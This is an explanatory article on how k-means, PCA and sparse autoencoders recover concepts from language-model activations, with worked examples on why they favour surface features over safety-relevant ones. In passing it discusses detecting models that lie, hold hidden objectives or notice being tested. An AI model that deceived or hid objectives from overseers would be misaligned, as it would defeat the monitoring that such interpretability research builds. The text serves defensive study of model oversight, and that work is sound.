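# What clustering and dictionary methods recover from neural network activations

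## What the methods do and what it means to recover a concept

Unsupervised concept discovery is a family of techniques for finding out what a neural network represents. A researcher runs many texts through the network, records the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and uses an algorithm to group those numbers or break them into parts. The researcher does not specify the concepts in advance. The techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its output. Much of the interest in them comes from AI safety researchers, who want to know whether a model represents a request as harmful, a statement as false or a situation as a test, even when its output gives no sign of it. It is unclear whether the techniques find such concepts or mostly find more obvious properties, such as the language and layout of the text.

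### Activations, layers and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the step for layer ℓ in this form:

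h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) update transforms what the token's own vector already holds. An *activation* is the vector at one layer for one token, or for a whole input if the researcher averages the vectors of its tokens or uses only the last token's. Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. A large collection of texts then gives a cloud of points, which clustering and dictionary methods describe.

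A single number in the list usually means little on its own. The running sum of updates has no preferred axes, so an engineer could rotate all the axes and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes. Researchers therefore look for directions at any angle. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

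*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons for networks to represent properties as directions. First, a layer's basic operation is to compare its input with a template and output a number that grows with the match, so layers naturally produce this kind of representation. Second, the next layer can pick out a property stored along a direction in a single step, because it begins with a weighted sum. Third, directions help a network generalise, so that what it has learned about French text can apply to both French recipes and French contracts.

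The linear picture has exceptions. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and researchers have described days of the week as lying on a circle, which no single direction captures. What should count as a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but were unhappy with this because "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. They adopted a working definition without much confidence in it.

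A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If features needed right angles, a model with a few thousand numbers per activation could hold only a few thousand features at each layer, which seems low for a system that handles dozens of languages and a wide range of facts. The *superposition hypothesis* is that networks hold more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, a reading along an inactive feature's direction is slightly off zero. If each feature is rare, few are active together, and the network can filter out most of the interference.

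*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example of superposition. It stores two features, each on (1) or off (0), in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means the first is on, −1 means the second is on, and 0 means neither is. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is again 0. If each feature is independently on for one input in a hundred, this happens on average once in ten thousand inputs.

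Superposition is still a hypothesis for real language models. Its best-known sign is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other produce the same effect if their directions are not aligned with the neurons' axes.

### Three ways to describe a cloud of activations

*k-means clustering* sorts activations into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. The algorithm starts by placing k points, the centroids, among the activations. It assigns every activation to the nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the average of the activations assigned to it. Some activations will now be nearer to a different centroid, so the algorithm assigns again, averages again, and stops when nothing changes. Neither step can raise the following quantity, which is the objective of k-means:

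J = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − μ(i)‖²

Here hᵢ is the i-th activation and μ(i) is the centroid of its cluster, so J is the sum of squared distances from the activations to their centroids. The procedure always stops, but different starting positions may lead to different clusters. Because J depends only on distance and not on meaning, the procedure groups activations that are close together, whatever makes them close.

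*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the axes along which activations vary most. It subtracts the average activation h̄ from every activation, then finds the unit vector u that maximises the average of (u · (hᵢ − h̄))². This u is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to u, and so on, up to the number of dimensions. Each activation has a coordinate on every axis and is not assigned to a group. PCA is fast and stable, but it can never return more directions than there are dimensions, so under superposition it cannot return one for every feature. Barez and colleagues add that perpendicular directions are a poor match for features that correlate or partly overlap.

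Researchers turned to the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) with superposition in mind. An SAE is a small network, trained on the activations of the large one, that learns a *dictionary*: a list of directions much longer than the number of dimensions. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. (The word dictionary also serves more loosely for any learned list of directions or regions that describes every activation, so a set of clusters counts as one.)

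The SAE works in two stages. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(W h + b)

This is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus an offset, with negative results set to zero, which is all that ReLU does. After training, most of the strengths in z are zero, and z is then the *sparse code*. The decoder multiplies each strength zⱼ by its direction dⱼ and adds everything up, with a fixed offset c:

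ĥ = c + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ ‖dⱼ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises any use of the dictionary. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. This version comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The penalty includes the length ‖dⱼ‖ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making the code any sparser. Penalising the *number* of active entries would be more natural, but that number changes in jumps, and the usual training procedure needs a slope to follow. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

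The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose activations each have 2,304 numbers. The largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues has about 34 million entries, which they call "features". Shi and colleagues prefer *latents*, and the distinction is worth keeping because the aim is to find out whether a latent matches a feature of the network.

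The usual measure of an SAE's overall fit is *explained variance*, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is only as accurate as always predicting the mean. Because it is computed over the whole activation, it does not directly measure how well the SAE recovers any particular concept.

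K-means, SAEs and PCA describe the same activation differently. Suppose a user asks in French, in a numbered list, how to forge a doctor's prescription. Suppose also that activation space has only three dimensions, with list format, French and harmful intent each lying along one axis, and that the activation is h = (6, 3, 1). If k-means has ended with two centroids, one at (6, 1, 0) among lists and one at (1, 4, 0) among French prose, the squared distances from h are 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 and 25 + 1 + 1 = 27. K-means therefore assigns the activation to the list cluster, and "list" is its entire description. An SAE whose dictionary happened to contain the three axes would give about 5.8 for list, 2.7 for French, 0.8 for harmful intent and zero for every other latent. These values are slightly lower than the coordinates of h because the sparsity penalty shrinks them. PCA would also give three coordinates,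 but along axes that depend on the whole data set, each of which might blend the three properties.

The weights in this example are made up, and harmful intent could well be strong in a real model. The example also assumes an ideal dictionary, and only experiments can show whether trained SAEs contain the network's true features. Regardless of the numbers, k-means gives one label and the SAE gives several.

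Returning more than one nearby cluster does not remove the difference. Rumbelow (2026), who proposes a clustering method for activations in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that this shows an activation is near A and near B, which is not the same as showing that it is made of A plus B. Smaller clusters help, but the method then needs many more of them. In one of Rumbelow's examples, the activation at a colour word carries the colour, the language of the sentence and the word's grammatical role. With ten colours, two languages and four roles, separating everything takes 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 clusters, and none of them stands for French alone. A dictionary of directions would need 10 + 2 + 4 = 16 entries.

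### Surface features and safety-relevant concepts

A *surface feature* is a property of a text's form or subject, such as a token, punctuation, format, length, language or topic. A *safety-relevant concept* is a property that bears on whether a model is safe, such as harmful intent in a request, deception, a hidden objective or awareness of being tested. Surface features don't reliably indicate safety-relevant concepts. "How do I kill a Python process?" contains a violent verb but is an ordinary programming question, while a polite request for a neighbour's daily movements may have harmful intent without containing any alarming word.

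A latent that detects the topic of deception is easy to mistake for one that detects when the model is lying. If a latent responds to novels about swindlers, dictionary entries for "deceit" and philosophers' writing on lying, it detects the topic. If it were also active while a model wrote an answer, that would not show that the answer is a lie. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of latents for such subjects, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

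A network that predicts text has to keep track of surface features such as language and format, so its activations contain them, and a faithful description of the activations should include them. But these features may crowd out the others. A feature's *salience* is the share of the variation in a set of activations that it accounts for, and the most salient feature is *dominant*. The objectives of all three methods favor salient features for mathematical reasons.

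Two concepts that always occur together are a harder case, because they can't be separated however salient they are. Suppose that every harmful request in a data set is a numbered list and every harmless one is prose. Let u be the network's direction for list format and v its direction for harmful intent, where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. Every activation then contains either u + v or neither vector. k-means can group the harmful requests into a cluster, but that cluster could equally represent list format. PCA finds variance along u + v but none along u − v, the direction that would distinguish the two concepts.

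An SAE with two latents, one along u and one along v, reconstructs u + v perfectly and incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along u + v also reconstructs it perfectly, and its penalty is λ times the length of u + v, which is √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. The merged latent has the lower loss even though we assumed the network has two features. Shi and colleagues make the same point by counting active latents, since using one latent for a conjunction activates fewer latents than using one for each part. This is the "cat plus car" problem in a case where one of the two concepts is a safety concept.

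A better algorithm would not solve this problem with the same data. If two properties always occur together, the activations look the same whether the network has one feature for the pair or two features that always fire together. Labels would not help either, because "harmful" and "list" would mark exactly the same examples, so a classifier trained to detect harm could rely on the format alone and make no mistakes. Examples of harmless lists or harmful requests in prose would help. Real data sets usually contain some of each, but a method may still not learn separate entries unless these examples are numerous and different enough for a separate entry to improve its objective.

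### Presence, recovery and discovery

Reports of success with these methods often run together three claims that need different evidence.

*Presence* is the claim that the activations contain information about the property, so that some function of the activation predicts it better than one could without the activation. The standard test is a *probe*, a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labeled activations and tests on new examples. A probe can score well by relying on a correlate of the property, such as format. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels to check that the score reflects more than the probe's capacity to fit patterns, but this control does not remove correlates from the data. A low score does not prove that the information is absent. In the code h = f₁ − f₂, for example, the best linear prediction of either feature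 explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are, while a reading with ReLUs is nearly perfect. Even when the information is present, later layers may never use it. To show that they do, a researcher has to alter the activation and observe the effect on the output.

*Recovery* is the claim that the method gives the property an entry of its own, one cluster or one latent that matches it closely enough to pass a stated test. On artificial data, where the researcher has chosen the true directions, the test can be geometric. Korznikov and colleagues take each true direction f and find the latent whose direction is closest to it in angle:

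recovery(f) = maxⱼ cos(f, dⱼ)

A value of 1 means a perfect match. Researchers don't know the true directions in a real network, so they use labelled examples and measure how well an entry separates those that have a property from those that lack it. A common score is the *AUROC*, the probability that the entry ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

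A concept can be present in the activations without a method recovering it as its own latent or cluster. For example, harmful intent might be spread over forty latents, each of which mainly tracks something else. A probe on all forty would detect it well, even though none of them is a latent for harm. Similarly, harmful requests might occupy one part of the "list" cluster without forming a cluster of their own.

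*Discovery* is the claim that a person without labels, given only the dictionary, would notice the entry and name it correctly. People usually name an entry by reading the inputs on which it is most active, or by having a language model read them and write a description. At one minute per entry, reading through a dictionary of 34 million entries would take more than sixty years without a break, so people need a way to choose which entries to read. They also have to recognise the concept when they reach its entry. If an entry's top twenty inputs are all requests for help with forgery and are all numbered lists, a reader may well settle on "numbered lists", which is accurate, and miss the forgery.

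Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a six-level scale, from information that some decoder can read to an explanation that predicts the network's behavior in cases not used to fit the explanation. The scale separates presence from recovery, and recovery from causal use. It has no level for discovery, presumably because discovery depends on the person searching as much as on the network.

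### Where labels come in

Whether an experiment is relevant to discovery depends on when it uses labels. A probe uses *labels at construction*, meaning that the labelled examples determine the direction itself. A simpler method, which subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, also uses labels at construction.

With *labels at selection*, a researcher builds the dictionary without labels, then uses labelled examples to pick the entry that best fits a concept. Rumbelow, the source of these terms, uses a benchmark of 500 named concepts, each with 72 texts that contain the concept and 72 that do not. For each concept, the procedure computes every cluster's AUROC on those 144 texts, keeps the cluster with the highest value, and tests it on held-back texts. In one of the dictionaries, it searches 5,796 clusters. A good result on the held-back texts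 is evidence of recovery, because the cluster existed before any labels were used, but it is weak evidence of discovery, because the researcher needed a name for the concept and 72 examples of it to find the cluster.

*No labels* is the strictest condition. Researchers must pick out an entry and say what it stands for without using labels, though they may use labels afterwards to check the answer. A researcher can easily break this condition without noticing, for example by searching a dictionary's machine-written descriptions for the word "deception". The search uses no labelled data, but the researcher has still supplied the concept.

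For a behaviour that people can name and illustrate, a probe is the more direct tool. But labels are scarcest for behaviours nobody has yet observed, which is a problem for safety. Developers cannot identify which activations come from a model pursuing an objective they do not know about. They can train a model to have a planted objective and take labels from that, or train a probe on a neighbouring concept with plenty of examples, such as plain false statements, and hope that it also detects the unseen behaviour. Both approaches require guessing what that behaviour will resemble. As Barez and colleagues note, supervised methods cannot discover features that nobody knew to look for, and this is the main reason for wanting methods that work without labels. For a clustering or an SAE to help, it has to give the unforeseen concept its own entry, and someone then has to find that entry among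 thousands or millions of others.

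## Why methods without labels favour strong and frequent features

### Clusters divide along the largest differences first

Suppose a data set contains four equally common kinds of request: harmful lists, harmless lists, harmful prose and harmless prose. Their activations are at the four points (±3, ±1). The first coordinate is 3 for lists and −3 for prose, and the second is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. A probe could classify the requests by either property without error. The two properties differ only in how far they move the activation.

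If k-means divides the points into two clusters by format, the centroids are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), every point lies 1 away from its centroid, and the mean squared error is 1. If it divides them by harmfulness, the centroids are (0, 1) and (0, −1), every point lies 3 away from its centroid, and the mean squared error is 9, so dividing by format gives a much better clustering.

K-means could still split the points by harmfulness by chance. The point (3, 1) has a squared distance of 9 from the centroid (0, 1) and 13 from (0, −1), so once the clusters follow harmfulness, no point changes cluster and the algorithm stops. But researchers usually run k-means from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest error, which discards this one.

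A third cluster splits one of the formats and lowers the error to 0.5. The clusters might then be harmful lists, harmless lists, and all prose. A fourth cluster lowers the error to zero. Harmfulness now affects every assignment, but the harmful requests are split evenly between two clusters, and a person reading the clusters has to notice what those two have in common.

The same arithmetic works for features that are not evenly split. If a feature is present in a fraction p of the activations, shifts them by s along its own direction, and is independent of everything else, then dividing the activations by that feature lowers the mean squared error by

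p(1 − p)s²

In the example, p is ½ for both features. The shift is 6 for format and 2 for harmfulness, so the reductions are 9 and 1 out of a total of 10. For a rare feature, 1 − p is close to 1, so the reduction is roughly frequency times squared strength.

As in the earlier example of colour words, each added feature multiplies the number of clusters needed. For n independent features, each present or absent, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a million for twenty. If harmfulness were the weakest of ten features, separating all ten would split the harmful requests across up to 512 clusters, one for each combination of the other nine features.

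Rumbelow shows this in a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B. The researcher sets a distance instead of a number of clusters, and each activation joins the nearest existing region if it is within that distance and otherwise starts a new one. The inputs were 300 short strings such as "40 (blue) red", each with a number, a background colour in brackets and a different final colour, and the activations came from the last token. A larger distance gave three regions, one for each final colour, and a smaller distance gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. Neither gave a region for a background colour alone.

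In a variant where yellow appeared only in the background, yellow never got its own region, although at a finer setting it split both the red and blue regions. Making the regions even finer reduced the match between regions and colour pairs from 0.99 with seven regions to 0.46 with 29, on an index where 1 means exact agreement, presumably because the extra regions were separating the numbers.

The activations contained information about the background colour. With three regions, the nearest region to an activation was always that of its final colour, and the second-nearest was always that of its background colour. Labelling each activation with only its nearest region discards this information, and recovering it from the distances requires some idea of what to look for.

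### Principal components

The four points have a variance of 9 along the format axis and 1 along the harmfulness axis. PCA therefore returns format as the first component, with 90% of the variance, and harmfulness as the second, with 10%. This is a better result than k-means gave, because harmfulness has its own component.

PCA recovers the two features in this example because they are uncorrelated and have different variances. If the variances were equal, every pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would do equally well, and PCA would not necessarily return the pair that matches the features. If the features were correlated, the components would no longer line up with them. For example, if three quarters of the harmful requests were lists and three quarters of the harmless ones were prose, the components would turn by about 10 degrees. On the second component, a harmful request in prose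 would then score 1.52 and a harmful list 0.45, so the "harmfulness" axis would partly measure format.

Real activations also have thousands of dimensions, so a researcher who looks at the first twenty principal components sees only the directions with the most variance. For a feature on its own axis, that variance is again p(1 − p)s².

The direction with the most variance can be a by-product of how the network routes information, rather than a safety-relevant concept or a surface feature of the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in the middle layers of ten open language models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component. The cause is a handful of extremely large values at a few token positions. These values depend little on the input and draw attention to those tokens whatever they contain.

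A high explained variance can therefore hide large errors outside the first component. If the first component holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is the reported unexplained share multiplied by 1/(1 − w). Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the first component. Losing a concept that accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variance lowers the explained variance by only 0.0001.

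### What a sparse autoencoder gains from one more latent

PCA and SAEs are more closely related than they look. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, cites a 1980s result that PCA minimises the reconstruction error of an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear. An SAE's training objective also includes squared reconstruction error, so it weights features in a similar way to PCA.

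Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of activations, always at strength s, and its direction is at right angles to everything else in the dictionary. If the dictionary has no latent for it, the reconstruction misses s² whenever the feature is active, which costs ps² on average. Now give it a latent of length 1 in the right direction. If the latent's strength is z, the loss on each active example is

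(s − z)² + λz

This is smallest at z = s − λ/2, where it equals λs − λ²/4. Subtracting that from s² and multiplying by p gives

gain = p(s − λ/2)² ≈ ps²

The approximation holds when s is large compared with the penalty λ. If s is below λ/2, the best strength is zero and the latent does not reduce the loss.

A format feature that is active on one token in ten at strength 1 therefore gains about 0.1. A concept that is active on one token in a million at strength 10 gains about 0.0001, a thousand times less, although it is ten times as strong when it occurs. It would need a strength of about 316 to gain as much as the format feature.

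A large enough dictionary should eventually include even a concept that reduces the loss only slightly. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, make this precise by treating training as a problem of allocating latents to features. They assume that each latent represents a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions, so the total loss is a sum over features. If every feature has strength 1 and its latent reproduces it exactly, the gain is p(1 − λ), and the best dictionary with N latents has one for each of the N most frequent features. As they note, Templeton and colleagues observed roughly this ordering by frequency in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

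Whether a rare concept gets a latent then depends on how many features rank ahead of it, and nobody knows that number. Suppose all features are equally strong and the i-th most common one has frequency 0.1/i. A concept that appears at one token in a million then ranks 100,000th, and a dictionary with 73,728 latents would not include it. If frequencies instead fall as 0.1/i^1.5, the same concept ranks about 2,150th and the same dictionary would include it. Under these idealised assumptions, the 34-million-latent dictionary from Templeton and colleagues would include it in both cases.

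Some features can take up many latents. If a feature varies continuously, as a position on a circle does, an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding latents that each cover a shorter arc. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, the loss on a single circle kept falling until it had dozens of latents. Suppose the loss on such a feature falls as n^−β with n latents, and the frequencies of the other features fall with rank i as i^−(1+α). When β is smaller than α, the next latent usually lowers the loss more on the common, continuous feature than on a rare one, and the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation with a single such feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

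Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs behave this way, because neither α nor β is known for a real network. When they let the points vary in distance from the origin as well as around the circle, the SAEs soon stopped adding latents. If features in real networks have that shape, the problem may not arise.

Training may also fail to find the best allocation. In a run of 500 million tokens, the amount Korznikov and colleagues use, a concept that occurs once per million tokens appears only about 500 times. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data for SAEs, treats it as a basic fact about training that very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. Korznikov and colleagues measured the same bias on their own artificial activations.

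### One stable cue against many small variations

The calculation so far gives each concept one direction. A concept might instead produce a large change in the activations but a different change each time, so that no single direction accounts for much of it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse this case for text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text often contains a recurring word such as "wait", while the reasoning itself can take countless forms. They write the activation as

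h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ to v_k are unit vectors, all perpendicular to each other. The recurring cue has direction v₁ and strength a. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It lies in the span of v₂ to v_k, and its coordinates along them are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1/(k − 1), so its average squared length is 1 whatever the value of k.

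Ma and colleagues then give the SAE a perfect dictionary of exactly these k directions and ask which strengths z minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute strengths. Because the directions are perpendicular, each coordinate can be solved separately, and the solution is the same as before. The coordinate moves λ/2 closer to zero, or becomes zero if it was already within λ/2.

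For the cue this means a strength of a − λ/2. For the variable part, their Theorem 3.1 bounds the average energy (squared length) that survives:

E‖(z₂, …, z_k)‖² ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u,  where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The quantity u measures how large the cut-off λ/2 is relative to b/√(k − 1), the typical size of one coordinate. Spreading the same energy over more dimensions makes each coordinate smaller and u larger, so the bound, which falls exponentially in u², gets smaller.

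If a = b = 1, the cue and the variable part have equal energy. With a penalty of 0.5 and 100 dimensions for the variable part, the cue keeps 75% of its strength, or 56% of its energy. A typical coordinate of the variable part is 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.25, so u = 2.5 and the bound on the share of its energy kept is about 1.4%. The exact average is about 0.24%, because only about one coordinate in eighty exceeds the cut-off, and those that do lose most of their size.

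The result depends heavily on these numbers. If the variable part has only four dimensions, or if the penalty is 0.1 instead of 0.5, then u is 0.5 and about 42% of the energy remains. In either case the bound is above 100%, so it is useless.

SAEs that keep only the K largest strengths have the same asymmetry, even though they don't shrink the strengths they keep. With the values above, the cue is almost certain to be among the K largest, so it keeps its full strength. Ma and colleagues show that K latents can capture on average at most a fraction K/(k − 1) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2) of the variable part's energy, which is about 12.6% for one latent and 100 dimensions. K therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the number of dimensions to capture a fixed share of that energy.

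The theorem covers an idealised calculation in which dictionary directions are perpendicular and variation is Gaussian. Neither assumption holds in practice, and the analysis leaves out training, during which the directions change. Ma and colleagues call the theory's value motivational, and use it to justify tests in which they insert cue words into other text and check whether real latents respond.

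The Gaussian assumption matters most for safety-relevant concepts. It gives g a mean of zero and no preferred direction, so instances of the behaviour share nothing except the cue. If all harmful requests share a reasonably strong direction, that direction behaves like v₁ and the theorem does not rule out finding it. The concern is with concepts that have no such shared direction. Deception could be one of these if the activations for a bluff, a misleading omission and a forged record have little in common beyond some typical phrase. The theorem does not show which case applies to a given concept.

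### Many decompositions fit the same data

The activations may not determine what the network's features are. The discussion above takes those features as given and covers only which of them a method would pick up.

Suppose format and harmfulness are independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂. Then w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard normal variables, and anything computed from z₁ and z₂ can be computed from w₁ and w₂ instead. We could therefore describe the data using either a format feature and a harmfulness feature, or two features that each mix format and harmfulness equally. Both descriptions predict exactly the same activations, so more data cannot show which is correct.

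*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a general version. It studies *disentanglement*, the attempt to learn a representation in which each number corresponds to one underlying factor, such as the colour or position of an object in an image. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be transformed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the distribution of the data unchanged. A representation learned from the data alone therefore cannot disentangle both the old factors and the new ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data.

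The theorem covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues say that it does not make the task hopeless in practice. Real data may have structure that favours one account over the others. A method then needs built-in assumptions that match that structure, and we cannot confirm from the data alone that they do.

The researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known factors, using six methods, six settings of each and 50 random starting points. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random start explained the rest. Good and bad runs were also hard to tell apart without labels. When the researchers took a setting that had scored well on one data set and applied it to another, it did at least as well on the same measure as a randomly chosen setting 59.3%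 of the time. These percentages do not carry over to SAEs, because the models were a different kind of autoencoder and were trained on simple images.

SAEs rely on the stronger assumption that each activation contains only a few features. In the example above, this favours the original account over the mixed one if the features are rarely active instead of normally distributed. When only format is active, the original account needs one non-zero number, while the mixed account needs two.

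Under some conditions, sparsity is enough to identify a dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data that are exact weighted sums of at most k entries from an unknown dictionary of m directions. They require that no two different combinations of at most k entries give the same vector. With enough suitable samples, any dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with at most k entries per sample must then match the original, up to the order and scaling of its entries. The result also holds for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions.

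The conditions are demanding. One of the results uses k + 1 random samples for every possible choice of k dictionary entries. For a dictionary of 16,384 entries with 64 active at a time, this is about 10¹⁸² samples, which is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018), which deals with dictionaries that have no more entries than dimensions, cites results in which roughly r log r samples are enough for r entries, provided the codes are sparse and follow an assumed random distribution. The requirement of exact reconstruction is a bigger problem for SAEs, which do not achieve it.

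Recent recovery theorems for SAEs also depend heavily on assumptions about how sparse and strong the features are. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable when each data point contains a limited number of them and each feature is large enough on average when present. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an activation almost never contains more than one feature. A weak concept that always occurs alongside several stronger ones meets neither theorem's conditions.

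Even when the dictionary is known, an activation may have more than one sparse code. Take four directions in a plane: e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), and the two diagonals d₊ = (1, 1)/√2 and d₋ = (1, −1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) can be written as 2e₁ + e₂, as 2.12d₊ + 0.71d₋, or as e₁ + 1.41d₊. Each code is exact and uses two entries, so a two-entry limit does not favour any of them, even though they differ in which features are active.

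Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable for some dictionaries, where a second encoder reconstructs the data equally well but activates different entries on some inputs. They also give conditions that nearly remove it. Entries that occur together must be close to perpendicular, and the combinations in which entries occur must vary enough. In particular, no two entries may always occur together, which was the problem when every harmful request was a numbered list.

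Delisle and Tan found a case of this ambiguity in trained SAEs. Let v be the direction of the huge first component and w any unit vector perpendicular to v. A single latent along v can reproduce the activation cv at strength c. Two latents along (v + w)/√2 and (v − w)/√2, each at strength c/√2, can also reproduce it, because the w parts cancel. Since w is arbitrary, there are infinitely many such pairs. Limiting only the number of active latents favours neither solution, as long as the SAE has latents to spare.

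Independent training runs settled on different solutions. In five of the models, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the network's predictions worsened without them. Of the top 50 in one run, between 43.5 and 48 on average had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 for a random 50. They then added a penalty on the size of the strengths, which favours the single latent, with a total strength of c, over the pair, with 1.41c. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Agreement between runs does not establish that the latents are features the network uses, and the same penalty makes an SAE merge two features that always occur together.

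### What can change the dominant feature

Methods without labels favour strong and frequent features because these features account for more of the variance in the activations, and researchers have considerable influence over where that variance lies.

Rescaling is the simplest case. Dividing the first coordinate of the points (±3, ±1) by 3 gives (±1, ±1), and k-means with two clusters then has an error of 1 whether it divides the points by format or by harmfulness. *Whitening* rescales every principal component to the same variance. Delisle and Tan cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening made SAE latents better at predicting labelled properties, even though reconstruction got worse. But whitening amplifies every low-variance direction, including those that contain only noise, so it does not single out safety-relevant concepts.

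Centring, which means subtracting the mean, matters when a method compares angles. If all four points also have a third coordinate of 100, the cosine similarity between opposite corners such as (3, 1, 100) and (−3, −1, 100) is 0.998, so all the points have nearly the same direction. After centring, that similarity is −1. Rumbelow centres activations because real ones share a large offset, then scales each to length 1 so that only its direction counts. Centring doesn't affect ordinary k-means, because shifting all the points equally doesn't change the distances between them.

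Which tokens are included can matter more than either. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text cuts the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. The same step barely affects Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stays at 99.7%. The layer matters too. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component is much less dominant at the final layer than in the middle.

If dropping a token does not work, a researcher can remove the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations without the first component and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error on the rest of the activation fell by 33.9%. The improvement was mostly in which latents ranked as important, and only 44% to 68% recurred across whole dictionaries.

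The choice of data probably has the largest effect, because a feature's frequency depends on the data set and not on the network. If a fraction p of the texts are harmful, the variance due to that feature is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is about 0.000001 when one text in a million is harmful and 0.25 when half are. The variance is therefore 250,000 times larger in the second data set, the same increase as making the feature 500 times stronger.

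Rumbelow clustered activations without labels, using only the final token of each prompt in a data set of this kind, with 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts. The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B have had further training to follow instructions and act as assistants. At the layers where the separation was clearest in these versions, 99% of the harmful prompts for Gemma and 100% for Llama fell into regions with no harmless prompts. In the original versions, the figure never exceeded 23% for Gemma and reached at most 53% for Llama at layers 10 to 14.

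So a safety-relevant concept can be among the strongest features of a set of activations. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and some of the separation could reflect their wording or topics. But the original models separated the same prompts much less well, so tuning must have made something related to harmfulness more prominent. Each dictionary had around 160 regions, so harmfulness only had to be strong enough to divide the prompts at that resolution, even if other features were stronger.

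The balance of the data set also helped, but whoever assembled it had to know which prompts were harmful. Researchers cannot balance a data set in this way for a concept they have not thought of.

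## What clusters of real activations contain

### Word classes and text domains

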